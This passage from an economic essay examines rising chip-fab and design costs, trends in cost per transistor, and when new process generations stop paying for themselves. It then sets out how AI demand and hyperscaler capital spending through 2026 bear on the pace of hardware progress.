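According to Rock's law, the cost of a whole chip factory, or fab, doubles about every four years. Gordon Moore credited the observation to Arthur Rock, an investor on Intel's board. The table compares the law with four figures. SemiWiki gives $4 million for a fab of the late 1960s or early 1970s. Moore said in 1995 that plants then under construction would cost more than $2 billion, and Quartz gives $14 billion for 2015. The fourth figure is an estimate for a 2 nm fab by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), reported in SemiMedia's *IBS* (2023).

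| Year | Cost of a leading fab | Time to double since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | $4 million | |
| 1995 | $2 billion | 2.8 years |
| 2015 | $14 billion | 7 years |
| 2025 | $28 billion | 10 years |

Over the whole period the cost doubled every 4.3 years on average, close to the rate the law predicts, but growth slowed markedly along the way. Applying the law from 1995 gives a cost of over $350 billion per fab by 2025. Company announcements are in line with the IBS figure. Samsung expects its fab in Taylor, Texas, to cost $25 billion. TSMC has committed $165 billion to a site in Arizona with six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, which is at most $27.5 billion per fab.

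In his 1995 speech, Moore said that capital costs were rising much faster than the industry's revenue, and that he increasingly thought money would determine the pace of progress. He had good reason to think so, since fab costs had doubled nearly nine times in 25 years, but over the next 30 years they doubled only four more times.

Fabs have also become larger, which accounts for part of the later increases in cost. The plant Moore described started 5,000 wafers a week, each 200 mm across. IBS assumes 50,000 wafers a month at 300 mm, which is about five times the area of silicon. Moore's plant would have cost a little over $10 billion at that size. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the same capacity costs $16 billion for TSMC's 5 nm generation, which went into production in 2020, and $28 billion to $30 billion for its 2 nm generation and the one after that,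 A16.

These figures come from different people, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that the cost of capacity per unit area rose by about half in the 25 years to 2020, which is less than inflation, and then by at least three-quarters in the next five years. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* attributes the latest increase to the larger number of EUV machines. Bajarin adds that chipmakers can reuse less of their old equipment. They kept 60% to 70% of it at the last major transition. But the 2 nm transistor has a new shape, and A16 also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so many older tools no longer fit the process.

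### Designing a chip

A chip's design budget pays for engineers to plan the circuit, lay it out and check it in simulation before a foundry makes anything. It also covers design software, ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, masks, and often the programs customers need to use the chip. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

The best-known estimates of chip design costs come from IBS, which put a 5 nm chip at $542 million in 2018 and has since put a 2 nm chip at $725 million. The newer figure includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking that the design does what its engineers intended), according to Shilov in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Outsiders have little to compare these estimates with because, as Design & Reuse explains, few chip companies will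 share their own figures, for fear of who might use them.

Engineers dispute the estimates mainly because IBS assumes a company that starts with no existing designs. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* argues that no chip has ever been made that way. Companies reuse circuit blocks, software and experience from earlier generations, and spread the cost of a new design over a family of products. Innovium, a networking-chip start-up, built its first chip with $150 million. Many AI accelerators are also simpler to design than their size suggests, because they repeat one small calculating unit many times.

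Estimates for a given generation have also fallen over time. In 2014 IBS expected a 16/14 nm chip to cost about $310 million, but by 2018 its estimate was $106 million. Its estimate for 28 nm fell from $85 million to $51 million. Either the early estimates were too high or design becomes much cheaper once engineers have learned a process and toolmakers have automated the hard parts. If the 2 nm estimate fell in the same proportions, it would end up at about $250 million to $435 million. Semiconductor Engineering nevertheless accepts that the published numbers are the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs.

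The cost of a single chip is the wrong measure for the companies that matter most to AI, because they develop whole platforms of processors, networking and software. TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU* reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of research for the whole Blackwell generation at "something like" $10 billion. The IBS figure is far too low for a company developing a new platform, though it is probably too high for a start-up with one product.

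### How costs can rise while chips get cheaper

The more chips a company sells, the less a large fixed cost adds to the price of each one. A company that spends $1 billion on research and design has to recover $10,000 per chip if it sells 100,000 chips, but only $200 per chip if it sells 5 million. Nvidia's $10 billion, spread over 5 million chips, would be $2,000 a chip. Huang gave the price of a Blackwell chip as $30,000 to $40,000, so research would account for between 5% and 7% of it. In this respect AI demand supports the acceleration argument, because a company whose sales grow tenfold can spend ten times as much on research without charging more per chip.

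Specialised chips benefit less. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* points out that nearly every large technology company now wants its own chip, which divides the market among more designs and leaves each with fewer sales to cover the cost of its masks and testing.

Higher demand lowers a fab's cost per wafer only until the fab is full. Suppose a chipmaker spreads the $28 billion cost of a fab over five years of production at 50,000 wafers a month, or 3 million wafers. The factory cost is then about $9,300 per wafer. At half capacity, it would be about $18,700. But if customers want 6 million wafers over the same period, the chipmaker has to build another fab, and the cost per wafer is still about $9,300.

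The cost of each transistor then depends on how many working ones fit on the wafer. As in Flamm's identity, that cost falls as long as density grows faster than the cost of a wafer. If a new process raises the cost of a wafer by 30% and doubles the number of transistors on it, each transistor costs 35% less. For decades the industry's figures looked roughly like this. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) explained that Moore's law had continued despite the rising cost of fabs because the number of transistors a fab produced rose faster.

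At 2 nm, however, the same arithmetic shows the cost per transistor rising by about 30%. IBS expects a 2 nm wafer to cost $30,000, 50% more than a 3 nm one, while the new process fits only about 15% more transistors into a typical mix of circuits (1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.3). IBS's wafer cost may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* found that IBS's cost for a 3 nm Apple chip, about $50, was well above the $34 to $40 it calculated from the chip's size. But any increase in wafer cost above about 15% would still raise the cost per transistor.

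### Whether transistors have stopped getting cheaper

Constantin reported that cost per transistor stopped falling around the 28 nm generation. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) supports this, showing that the cost followed Moore's law fairly closely from 2004 to 2012 and then levelled off. The data come from a 2019 presentation by Qualcomm, which designs phone chips and pays foundries to make them, so they reflect one large buyer's experience.

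Forecasts from the time were less uniform. Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, recalls that his own firm, IBS, predicted in 2012 that a logic gate (a small group of transistors) would cost more at 20 nm and at 16/14 nm than in earlier generations. By 2015 he expected 10 nm to break this pattern and bring one more large benefit from shrinking. At 3 nm, the benefit depended heavily on the chip's design. SemiAnalysis calculated that most chips would gain only about 30% in density, compared with 56% in the best case, so their transistors would cost more. It added that companies were changing their designs to avoid this higher cost.

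Estimates agree better for the newest generations. Bajarin's model puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, a rise that follows a nearly flat period. He is more confident of the direction than of the level, since he had to piece together wafer prices, densities and the share of chips that work. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also concludes that cost per transistor is rising, because wafer costs now rise faster than density. He is an analyst who championed Moore's law for more than forty years, so he had no obvious motive to reach this conclusion. No foundry publishes its cost per transistor, and all these figures are outside estimates.

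Nvidia's prices, however, suggest that transistors kept getting cheaper after 28 nm. The P100 of 2016, a 16 nm chip, had 15.3 billion transistors. Blackwell has 208 billion, or 13.6 times as many, and the GB300 version costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did. The price per transistor therefore fell by about 60% in nine years, or 10% a year, even though the newer chip comes with far more memory. That is a third of the rate Flamm measured for chips between the 1970s and 1990s.

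The same two chips show how computing per dollar can improve quickly even when transistors get cheaper slowly. Cheaper transistors account for a factor of only 2.5 in the 37-fold gain between them. The remaining factor of nearly 15 comes from getting more calculations out of each transistor, using circuits specialised for AI and shorter number formats. Stanford University calls specialised hardware the only known way to keep raising performance per dollar and per watt. Some of these gains will be hard to repeat, because Blackwell can already calculate with 4-bit numbers, which leaves little room to shorten them further.

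Buyers may also have good reason to pay more for each transistor, because newer transistors are faster and use less electricity. CSET estimated in 2020 that AI developers who used older chips would face costs and delays at least ten times as great. Designers can limit the extra expense by using the newest process only for the main calculating parts and an older process for the rest, then joining the pieces in one package, as AMD does.

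None of this has yet had to offset a sharp rise in transistor costs. Blackwell, which drove the jump in price-performance up to the end of 2025, uses a process from TSMC's 5 nm family, which is at the cheap end of Bajarin's curve. If his estimate is right, an AI chip made with A16 will need about twice the performance per transistor to match Blackwell's manufacturing cost per calculation.

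## When the next generation of chips stops paying for itself

A chipmaker develops a new process only if it expects the process to add more profit than it costs to develop. This investment rule is a more exact form of premise 2, that companies pay for research only while they expect sales to repay it:

extra profit per wafer × wafers sold > fixed cost of development

Extra profit here means profit after materials and factory costs, beyond what the company would earn from its present process. A company that keeps its present process while a rival adopts a new one loses customers, so competition can justify a new process even if it doesn't raise the industry's total profit. Profits are also worth less the later they arrive. A company that needs a return of 10% a year values a dollar ten years away at 39 cents.

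As development costs rise, most companies have to stop developing new processes before the industry as a whole does. Suppose a new process will bring in $60 billion of extra profit over its life, the companies offering it share this equally, and each has to develop the process for itself. If development costs each company $10 billion, six companies can recover their money. At $20 billion, three can, and at $40 billion, only one can. Above $60 billion, no company will develop the process, even if engineers know how to make the transistors smaller.

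That last threshold is the economic limit, which Kiel University's *Moore's Law* describes as the point where engineers can make a chip but it is too expensive to sell. It comes before the physical limit only if development costs outgrow profits while engineers can still shrink transistors.

The number of chip manufacturers has already fallen from 20 at the 130 nm generation to five at 22/20 nm, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the weak points of the chip industry. The essay also points out that a high factory price does not by itself end Moore's Law. A $100 billion factory would be a good investment if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those from a $10 billion one, though it might take a coalition of companies to raise the money. The factory would also have to stay busy. In MIT Technology Review's *The High Cost of Upholding Moore's Law* (2010), Intel's head of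 manufacturing, Brian Krzanich, called a half-empty factory the most expensive thing on the planet.

### Forecasts of an economic limit

Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, applied this reasoning to the whole industry by comparing the cost of a factory with world economic output. A single factory can't take an ever larger share of that output. They thought "economically unlimited growth" might soon end. Transistor counts would then grow more slowly and take some additional years to reach the physical limit. They compared this with 1975, when Moore lowered his forecast of growth because clever circuit layouts had little more to add.

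The table extends the comparison to 2025, using the factory costs from the previous section and world output in each year's prices.

| Year | Leading fab | World output | Fab as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | $4 million | $3 trillion | 0.0001% |
| 1995 | $2 billion | $31 trillion | 0.006% |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $75 trillion | 0.019% |
| 2025 | $28 billion | $110 trillion | 0.025% |

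The cost of one chip factory as a share of world output grew by about 17% a year from 1970 to 1995. At that pace, it would reach 1% by about 2028. Since 2015 the share has grown by only about 3% a year, and at that pace it would take more than a century to reach 1%. Chips kept improving even after factory costs stopped growing much faster than the economy.

Transistor counts have grown more slowly, as Rupp and Selberherr expected. Nvidia's largest chip had 3 billion transistors in 2010. Its Blackwell chip has 208 billion, but they are split across two pieces of silicon, so each piece has about 35 times as many as the 2010 chip. The number per piece has therefore doubled roughly every three years instead of every two. Cost may not be the main reason, since extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography also arrived more than ten years late.

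More definite forecasts were less accurate. In 2003 *Why Quantum Information Processing* extrapolated from rising costs that a chip factory would cost about $40 billion by 2010, but MIT Technology Review put the actual cost that year at $3 billion to $5 billion. Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009) reported a forecast by the market researcher iSuppli that chipmaking tools would become too expensive to pay off once features shrank below 20 nm. The industry has since put at least six smaller generations into volume production. HPCwire (2009) came closer by arguing that the part of Moore's law breaking down was the fall in cost per transistor. By several estimates, that cost levelled off after the 28 nm generation.

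*Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?* (Hutcheson, 2010) responded to a prediction that factories would soon cost $100 billion. The forecasters had mistaken growth in factory size for rising costs. Toshiba was then building a memory factory for $8.5 billion, but it was to process 240,000 wafers a month. Scaled down to the usual 100,000, it would have cost $3.5 billion. Hutcheson calculated that factory cost per wafer had been flat for 20 years.

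They had also assumed that demand would stay the same. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) observes that the near-term obstacles are always about cost and capital, and that people dismiss them by pointing to new markets for electronics, a larger population and a growing world economy. That argument has held so far, but it depends on a new market appearing each time.

### Who stopped and who carried on

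The whole chip industry abandoned a move to larger wafers. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of the standard 300 mm wafer, and many manufacturing steps cost about the same regardless of wafer size, so chipmakers hoped for cheaper chips. But toolmakers would have had to redesign nearly every machine for a handful of buyers, who would then need fewer machines for the same output. Although Intel contributed €553 million to ASML's research, ASML paused its work on 450 mm machines in 2013, and the project never recovered.

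McKinsey's *Moore's law*, published that autumn, warned that cost per transistor was levelling off below 28 nm. It said the old trend could resume if EUV and 450 mm wafers both succeeded, but Moore's law might end if they failed. EUV reached production about four years after the date McKinsey gave for the tools, and 450 mm wafers never did. The industry kept shrinking transistors but gave up a cheaper way of processing silicon. The outcome looks most like another of McKinsey's scenarios, in which performance keeps rising but the cost advantage of each new generation disappears.

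In 2017, GlobalFoundries' chief executive estimated that a 7 nm factory would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and a 5 nm one $14 billion to $18 billion, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. In August 2018, under a new chief executive, the company decided on its own to stop developing its 7 nm process indefinitely and concentrate on older ones. AMD, its most important customer for advanced chips, had TSMC make its 7 nm processors instead. Those orders helped pay for TSMC's process, though they could not support a third or fourth developer.

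Such exits help reconcile two figures that seem to conflict. McKinsey estimated that developing the 22 nm process cost about 45% more than developing the 32 nm one, but Bloom and colleagues' data imply that research across the industry rises only 14% for each doubling of density. The number of manufacturers fell from 20 to five over the five generations from 130 nm to 22 nm, a drop of about a quarter per generation. If a quarter of the companies leave and each of the rest spends 45% more, total spending rises by about 10%.

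This comparison is rough, because McKinsey's figure covers one step and process development is only part of the industry's research, but it supports the stopping argument. Research costs may have risen slowly partly because companies stopped duplicating one another's work. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain at the leading edge, so little duplication is left to remove. If costs per company keep rising at McKinsey's rate, the total could rise faster than it did in the past.

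Intel came close to leaving too. In July 2025 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave reasoning that closely matches the investment rule. Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* quotes him as saying that Intel could earn a reasonable return on processes up to and including 18A by making only its own products, but that the next process, 14A, needs so much more capital that it also requires a large outside customer. Tan (2025), in *Steps in the Right Direction*, told employees that Intel would invest in 14A only on confirmed customer commitments. He also cancelled planned projects in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio, because Intel had built too much without enough demand.

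Intel said in its quarterly filing that it might "pause or discontinue" 14A and the processes after it without a significant outside customer, as PC Gamer's *I do not subscribe to the belief that if you build it* reported. CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell* noted that Intel had not yet won such a customer for its foundry business.

Within a year, demand had changed the calculation. Intel (2026) reported second-quarter sales of $16.1 billion, up 25% on the year before, and sales in its data-centre and AI division rose 59%. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. In July 2026 Intel committed to volume production of 14A in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*).

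Intel made this commitment without naming an outside customer for 14A, and its results still listed the search for one among the company's risks. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) described eight companies as evaluating the process. In November Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A but did not name the company (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer will use an improved version called 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). By December some foundry customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*).

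Intel's expected sales had risen, largely because of AI, and nothing suggests that 14A had become cheaper to develop. The acceleration argument supposes that demand keeps a project going in this way. The American government had also taken a large stake in Intel, however, so the case is not purely commercial. Even if Intel had dropped 14A, the industry would not have stopped, because TSMC was planning a competing process for about the same time.

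Chipmakers also disagreed about when to buy ASML's $400 million lithography machines. These "High-NA" machines gather light over a wider angle than ordinary EUV machines, so they print finer lines. They cost about twice as much, so if both types processed wafers equally fast, the new one would pay for itself only where a single exposure replaced more than two. Intel bought early, and by mid-2026 it was using them in volume production of some Panther Lake laptop processors. TSMC said in 2024 and 2025 that its A16 and A14 processes could do without them. Ars Technica reported in 2026 that the top chipmakers had embraced the machines. TSMC kept developing new processes despite its reluctance, since it planned to get more out of the machines it already had.

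### Buyers who leave and buyers who have enough

Profits can also fall short because buyers leave. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, described how this could happen to general-purpose processors. For decades, better processors attracted more users, whose purchases funded further improvement. If improvement slows, users with a specialised task have more reason to switch to a chip designed for it. General-purpose chips then bring in less money and improve even more slowly, so more users leave.

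Slower progress in general-purpose chips can give specialised chips much longer to repay their design cost. Suppose a specialised chip is ten times as fast as a general-purpose one. If general-purpose chips improve by 50% a year, they catch up in less than six years, and few users will buy enough specialised chips in that time to repay the design cost. If they improve by 10% a year, they take 24 years to catch up.

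This argument applies better to processor design than to manufacturing. A company that replaces Intel processors with Nvidia accelerators still needs a foundry, so its money still supports process research. AI accelerators have become a large source of demand for advanced manufacturing, although *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* predicted that specialised circuits would stay on older processes and leave the newest to processors, graphics chips and memory. Had that happened, the market for each new process would have shrunk as users specialised. Bajarin argues that AI gave the industry a new reason to keep advancing after cost per transistor had stopped falling, and that without it leading-edge manufacturing would probably have hit a much firmer limit.

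*Supply, demand, and technological progress*, a 2014 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that each intermediate step also has to pay for itself. A thousandfold improvement might never attract investment, even if it would be worth far more than it costs, because the total investment is too large and too uncertain. For the same reason, it said, the prospect of machines far beyond human ability in thirty years does not persuade companies to fund the chips needed in the meantime. Discounting supports this, since at 10% a year, $100 billion in thirty years is worth less than $6 billion now, even if success is certain.

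The post adds that progress needs a series of ever larger groups of buyers, each willing to pay a little less than the last, because a few rich buyers are not enough to sustain it. If 30 people will each pay $100 for a product that costs $10 to make, the seller makes a profit of $2,700, and halving the production cost adds only $150. If 300 people will each pay just $10, the seller makes no profit at first, but halving the production cost adds $1,500.

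The example assumes that each person buys one item. If the 30 rich buyers each wanted 100, halving the cost would add $15,000. The market for AI hardware is closer to this second case, since a few companies buy enormous numbers of chips. The requirement that every step pay for itself is harder to avoid, but AI has met it in recent years because the buyers of today's accelerators are paying to run and improve today's models. Governments can also fund research that would pay off only much later, as they did in the early years of EUV.

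The author also doubted that people's demand for better hardware grows in proportion to what they already have. Ordinary documents used to fill a 270-megabyte disk, but few of the author's friends came close to filling 120 gigabytes. If the same happened across computing, the extra profit from each doubling would shrink even if research costs stayed level.

### How long research can outgrow the economy

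A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that a step too expensive today becomes affordable later if the economy keeps growing. For how long this works depends on how much faster research costs grow than output. Take research spending of $100 billion a year, a rough figure for the whole world, growing at 7%, and world output of $110 trillion growing at 3%. Research is now about 0.09% of output, so it has to grow elevenfold relative to output to reach 1%:

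years = ln(11) ÷ [ln(1.07) − ln(1.03)] ≈ 63

At two years per doubling, this allows about thirty doublings, or a billionfold improvement. The threshold of spending 1% of world output on chip research is arbitrary but high, since the world spends only 2% to 3% of output on all research and development. The chip market would also have to be much bigger. If chip companies kept spending 18% of their sales on research, as American ones did in 2025, sales would have to reach about 5.5% of world output.

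The starting figure matters less than the growth rate. If the industry already spends $200 billion, the time falls to 45 years. If research costs grow by 10.5% a year, the rate Nintil's figures imply for TSMC and the toolmakers, it falls to 34 years even from the original $100 billion. These figures show that the size of the world economy will not force research spending to level off soon, though they don't forecast when progress will stop. If spending does level off in the next decade or two, the more likely reason is that buyers want fewer chips.

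### What flat spending would do

In the research model from earlier, this would slow hardware progress much less than some AI forecasters expect. They think it would end the hardware trend almost at once, because if spending on chips stopped growing, research would stop growing too, and gains in computing per dollar would fall to nearly zero.

With r at 5, performance doubles five times when total research to date doubles. Spending has grown by about 7% a year, so all past research adds up to only about 14.4 years of spending at the present rate (1 ÷ 0.0693). If spending stays flat from now on, the total doubles in another 14.4 years, and the industry gets five doublings in that time instead of the usual ten years. With λ at 1, the time needed for n doublings is

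years = 14.4 × (2^(n/r) − 1)

The next doubling takes 2.1 years, barely longer than the two years it would take if spending kept growing. The fifth takes 3.7 years.

The result depends on r. Each row below assumes that performance has doubled every two years until now. The first figure in the formula changes with r, because a lower r means research must have grown faster to keep up that pace.

| Research spending from now on | Next doubling | Five doublings |
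|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 2.0 years | 10 years |
| Flat, r = 5 (close to the main estimate) | 2.1 years | 14 years |
| Flat, r = 3.3 (TSMC and toolmakers) | 2.2 years | 18 years |
| Flat, r = 1.8 (*GATE*) | 2.4 years | 30 years |

The last row combines *GATE*'s r with a λ of 1. With *GATE*'s own λ of 0.14, flat spending would produce five doublings in about 11.5 years. A λ that low means additional researchers speed up progress very little, so the industry loses little by not hiring them.

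A plateau in research spending would therefore slow the trend gradually. With r at 5, yearly gains would fall from 41% to about 23% after ten years and 12% after thirty. Even if spending suddenly halved, the next doubling would take 4.3 years. The claim of near-zero gains is wrong because research would continue even if it stopped growing. According to the 2014 post, cheaper production methods discovered during a boom also remain available after demand falls.

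In the model, companies can spread their research smoothly over time, whereas the investment rule applies to whole generations. With flat sales, a company can still afford a more expensive generation if it sells each one for longer. A process that stays in use for 2.5 years instead of two brings in about 25% more revenue, enough to cover a development cost about 25% higher. But longer sales can't cover an unlimited development cost. For a company that needs a return of 10% a year, extra profit that continued forever would be worth only ten times its yearly amount today, so a process that cost more than that to develop would never pay for itself.

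## How much buyers will pay for AI computing

Companies buy AI accelerators to train models, write software or answer customers' questions, and what they will pay depends on how much money that work brings in. Economists call this derived demand. Premise 3 of the acceleration argument, that advanced AI raises the amount buyers will spend on computing, therefore depends on how valuable AI's work is and how much of that value companies receive from their customers.

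A Blackwell chip costs about $35,000, the middle of the range Huang gave. If it lasts five years and its owner wants a return of 10% a year, it has to earn about $9,200 a year after paying for electricity, cooling and staff, or a little over a dollar for every hour it runs. Companies keep buying as long as one more chip's work is worth more than that.

Epoch AI's model of the economy, *GATE*, works on the same principle: more computing widens the range of tasks AI can do and adds "digital workers" to each of them, and the extra output pays for more computing. But *GATE* sets investment at the level a planner would choose to benefit consumers most, and it has no sellers competing on price. It therefore estimates what computing is worth to society, which can be much more than sellers can charge.

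### Price elasticity

Price elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is constant, then

quantity = k × price^(−ε), so total spending = price × quantity = k × price^(1−ε)

where k stands for everything else that affects demand. Halving the price multiplies spending by 2^(ε−1). With ε at 1.5, spending rises by 41%. With ε at 1, it stays the same, and with ε at 0.5 it falls by 29%. Cheaper computing enlarges the market in money terms only if elasticity exceeds one.

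The threshold is higher in the research model from earlier sections, because each doubling of price-performance takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If chip companies spend a fixed share of their sales on research, and demand changes only in response to price, then sales keep up with research costs only if ε is at least 1 + 1/r.

| Estimate of r | Extra cost of each doubling | Elasticity needed |
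|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (main estimate) | 14% | 1.20 |
| 3.3 (TSMC and toolmakers) | 23% | 1.30 |
| 1.8 (*GATE*) | 46% | 1.55 |

Rising pay for researchers lifts the first of these to about 1.23. Above the threshold, the trend would speed up even without AI. Below it, progress slows unless something else, such as better AI, raises demand at a given price.

Chips are only part of the cost of an AI service, which makes the threshold harder to reach. If they account for half the cost, halving their price makes the service only a quarter cheaper. Demand for chips would then have an elasticity of 1 only if demand for the service had an elasticity of about 2. But developers also respond to cheaper computing by using more of it for each answer, for example by letting a model reason for longer, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

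Better software raises the same issue. Meta told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run, but that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). At ten times the efficiency, the same work would take a tenth of the chips, so Meta would need more chips only if people used Muse more than ten times as much.

### How elastic demand has been

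World chip sales grew from about $21 billion in 1985 to about $144 billion in 1995, or 21% a year. Flamm's quality-adjusted prices fell by about 30% a year over that period, so the quality-adjusted quantity of chips rose by about 73% a year. If lower prices were the only cause, elasticity was about 1.5. Allowing for economic growth of 6% a year, not adjusted for inflation, reduces it to about 1.4. That is probably still too high, because 1985 was a slump year and 1995 a boom year, and because Flamm's prices cover only memory and microprocessors. Even so, 1.4 is above the threshold for the main estimate of r.

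The same calculation gives an implausibly high elasticity for AI accelerators. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, spending rose 16-fold and computing per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so buyers got 40 times as much computing. If lower prices had caused all of that increase, the elasticity would be 4. But by the middle of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre sales had already grown about sixfold, while computing per dollar had barely improved. Buyers wanted more computing at nearly the same price because AI models had become more useful.

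Sales of AI services follow the same pattern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the AI developer Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Without the cuts and discounts, it would have been about $17.6 billion, so purchases measured at the old prices grew by about half while prices fell by 3% to 4%. Such a small price change can't explain much of the growth.

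This evidence supports premise 3 better than it measures elasticity. AI has shifted the whole demand curve, and the product kept changing over the few years observed, so nobody can estimate elasticity reliably from them. Demand seems inelastic over short periods. Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, but it bought enough at short notice to go from an operating profit to a loss.

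### Spending and revenue at the end of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, by Fitzgerald's count. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. In 2025 they spent roughly $410 billion, including $91.4 billion by Alphabet, according to *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. They gave no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

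| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | about $410 billion | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion expected |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined run rate | $30 billion (end of year) | $105 billion (August) | |
| World chip sales | $792 billion | $1.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion forecast |

A run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The figures in the second row come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

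OpenAI's revenue figure depends on how it counts sales made through cloud companies. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share on some of these sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI's annualised revenue in the autumn was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. OpenAI reportedly expected a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*).

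The chip industry's sales are on course to more than double in 2026. They were $791.7 billion in 2025 (Tsai, *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T*, 2026). World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the industry's figures, expects them to reach $1.80 trillion in 2026 and $2.60 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027*, 2026).

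Memory accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 2026 increase. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 345% to $1.02 trillion, and sales of logic chips, which include processors and accelerators, to rise 55% to $464.5 billion, according to *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A new fab takes three to five years to build, so memory makers cannot quadruple output within a year, and most of the increase in memory sales must come from higher prices.

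AI's share of chip sales is hard to state. Buyers spent $60 billion on accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, which at an annual rate equals about 30% of that year's chip sales. That figure leaves out the ordinary processors, storage and networking chips in the same data centres. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports that WSTS raised its 2026 forecast mainly because of memory for AI infrastructure. But phone and computer makers pay the higher memory prices too, so AI has caused more of the increase in chip sales than AI companies have paid for.

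### Railways, telecoms and AI

As a share of national output, the AI boom is already larger than the telecom boom but well short of the railway one. The four technology companies' spending in 2026 equals about 2.3% of American output, though some of it goes abroad, and $1 trillion in 2027 would be about 3%. American telecom companies spent about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of American output. British railway companies spent around 7% of national output on construction in 1847, the peak of the railway mania.

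Both earlier booms ended badly for investors. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value after 1845, and American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending within three years of 2000. But railway construction kept rising for two years after share prices peaked, because shareholders had promised to pay for their shares in instalments. AI developers have made similar promises. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, and that some of them require Anthropic to pay even if it uses less. These contracts could keep spending up for a while after investors lose confidence, as long as the companies that signed them can pay.

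Railways and optical fibre stayed useful for decades, so later users benefited even where the first investors lost money. Much AI equipment won't last that long. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If customers took ten years to arrive, the owner would still have the building but little useful computing.

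### What the equipment has to earn

The equal yearly sum that repays an investment K over n years, with a return of i on the money still outstanding, is

yearly sum = K × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^(−n))

For $600 billion at 10% over five years, this comes to $158 billion a year, which has to be left over after paying for electricity, repairs and staff. The $600 billion is a round number for the AI part of the four companies' spending in 2026, which also covers warehouses and ordinary computing. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter.

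The last column below assumes that half of what customers pay for AI is left to pay for equipment. The other half covers running costs and the AI developers' staff and sales costs.

| Life of the equipment | Needed each year after running costs | Needed from customers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $241 billion | $483 billion |
| 4 years | $189 billion | $379 billion |
| 5 years | $158 billion | $317 billion |
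| 6 years | $138 billion | $276 billion |
| 8 years | $112 billion | $225 billion |

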